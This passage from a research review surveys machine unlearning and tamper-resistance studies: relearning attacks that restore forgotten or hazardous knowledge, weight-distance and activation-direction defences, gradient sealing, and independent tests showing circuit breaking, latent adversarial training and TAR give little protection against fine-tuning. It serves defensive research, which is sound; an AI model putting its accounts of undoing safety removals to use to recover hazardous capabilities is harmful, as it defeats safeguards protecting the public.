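Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied the problem in image classifiers small enough that they could train a comparison model from scratch. In the main experiment, they tried to make a classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A model trained without those pictures classified just under half of them correctly. After unlearning, several models scored about the same, so the unlearning seemed to have worked.

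Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the pictures they were supposed to remember. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, although the fine-tuning included none of them. The model trained from scratch stayed at about 50%, so the information must have survived in the weights of the other models. The effect was somewhat weaker when the fine-tuning used new pictures instead of ones from the original training set.

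The methods that resisted this best were generally those that had moved the weights furthest from their original values. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance as

d = √( Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² )

where θ₀ᵢ is the original value of weight i and θᵢ is its value after unlearning. They then designed methods to increase d. One added random noise to every weight and retrained the model on the pictures it should keep. Another rewarded the model during training for moving away from its starting point. Both resisted relearning much better than the existing methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

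By this measure, the deletions in earlier sections are very small changes. If the deleted weights are of typical size, setting one weight in 100,000 to zero moves the model √(1/100,000), or about 0.3%, of the distance from its original weights to all zeros. This fits the finding that 30 examples restored much of the harmful compliance, though nobody has tested whether the pattern from image classifiers holds for pruned language models.

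However, moving a model's weights a long way does not guarantee that a removal will last. Rescaling pairs of matrices can move the weights that far without changing the model's outputs or removing any knowledge. Distance probably predicted resistance in these experiments because the methods that moved the weights far also disrupted the model's stored knowledge.

### Changing the less prominent parts of a representation

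In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined a model's activations to find the cause of rapid relearning. They collected the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the material to be forgotten and found that a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest.

Ordinary unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions, and retraining reversed these changes most easily, often by more than 90%. A simplified mathematical model of training gives a reason. After T steps of retraining, the share of the change that is reversed in direction k is roughly

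1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

Here σₖ² is the amount of variation in that direction and c is a constant. If c σₖ² T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the same retraining reverses 3%. According to this formula, an attacker could still reverse 95% of the change in that minor direction with a hundred times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice the training signal in minor directions largely averages out, so more steps would not reliably reverse the change there.

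Their method subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor ones. Like Deeb and Roger, they tested it by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and asking it about the others. The table shows accuracy on hazardous questions about computer security, where guessing would score 25% and the original model scored 57.6%. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant directions from the gradients instead.

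| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with minor directions | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor directions | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Targeting minor directions helped only a little by itself, and most of the improvement came from CIR. Together, the two techniques kept accuracy within about seven points of guessing while reducing general knowledge by less than half a point. Results for hazardous biology and for the dates of historical events were similar. This is a large improvement on the methods that Deeb and Roger tested.

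But this test measures only whether old knowledge returns, and an attacker who has the missing facts can train the model on them directly. Xiao and colleagues also leave resistance to jailbreaks and compression for future work.

### Trying to block new learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, address the more difficult case in which someone supplies the model with forbidden material. They aim to make the model slow to learn it.

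They first showed that ordinary unlearning does not achieve this. They took a model with two billion weights that had never seen certain facts about invented authors, and applied unlearning to a few of those facts. They then fine-tuned it on other facts about the same authors. Fine-tuning raised a score for how readily the model reproduced those other facts from 0.03 to 0.26 when the unlearning method was RMU, and from 0.11 to 0.33 when it was NPO.

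Li and colleagues also predicted which neurons the fine-tuning would use by training a disposable copy of the model. Blocking updates through the top 10% of these neurons in each layer reduced the learning by about 24%. These neurons evidently mattered, but most of the learning took place without them, much as fine-tuning succeeded despite the frozen weights in Wei and colleagues' experiment with refusal.

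One defence uses the fact that common activation functions are almost flat when a neuron's input is strongly negative, so the gradient for the neuron's incoming weights is close to zero. The model is trained so that forbidden material gives selected neurons strongly negative inputs. Later training on that material then barely changes the weights leading into those neurons.

Li and colleagues report that the method resists reversal better than ordinary unlearning in several model families. But the protection depends on the inputs staying negative, and an attacker can also change the earlier parts of the network that produce them.

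### Independent tests

Defences often look better in their developers' own tests than in later ones. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) compared three defences on Llama 3 models with eight billion weights. The first was a form of circuit breaking. The second, latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's activations during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. The third, TAR, trains the model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks.

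Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tuned each model on hazardous material for 500 steps and tested it every 100 steps. They multiplied two results, so that a model could not score well by losing all its abilities:

score = (1 − accuracy on hazardous biology) × accuracy on general questions

Averaged over the attack, latent adversarial training scored 0.321, circuit breaking 0.297 and TAR 0.145. An undefended Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 0.316. By this measure, none of the three defences clearly helped, but the undefended model was a slightly newer version and each test had only 100 questions.

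TAR kept accuracy on hazardous biology to about 8%, but accuracy on general questions averaged only 14%. Guessing would give 25% on both, because the questions have four options. The model had apparently stopped giving usable answers to most questions of any kind, so its low score on hazardous biology is not evidence that it had lost that knowledge. Guessing every answer would have given an overall score of about 0.19, higher than TAR's.

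Other researchers have had similar trouble with TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because two earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. Siddiqui and colleagues added it to other unlearning methods in image classifiers and found that it gave no further protection.
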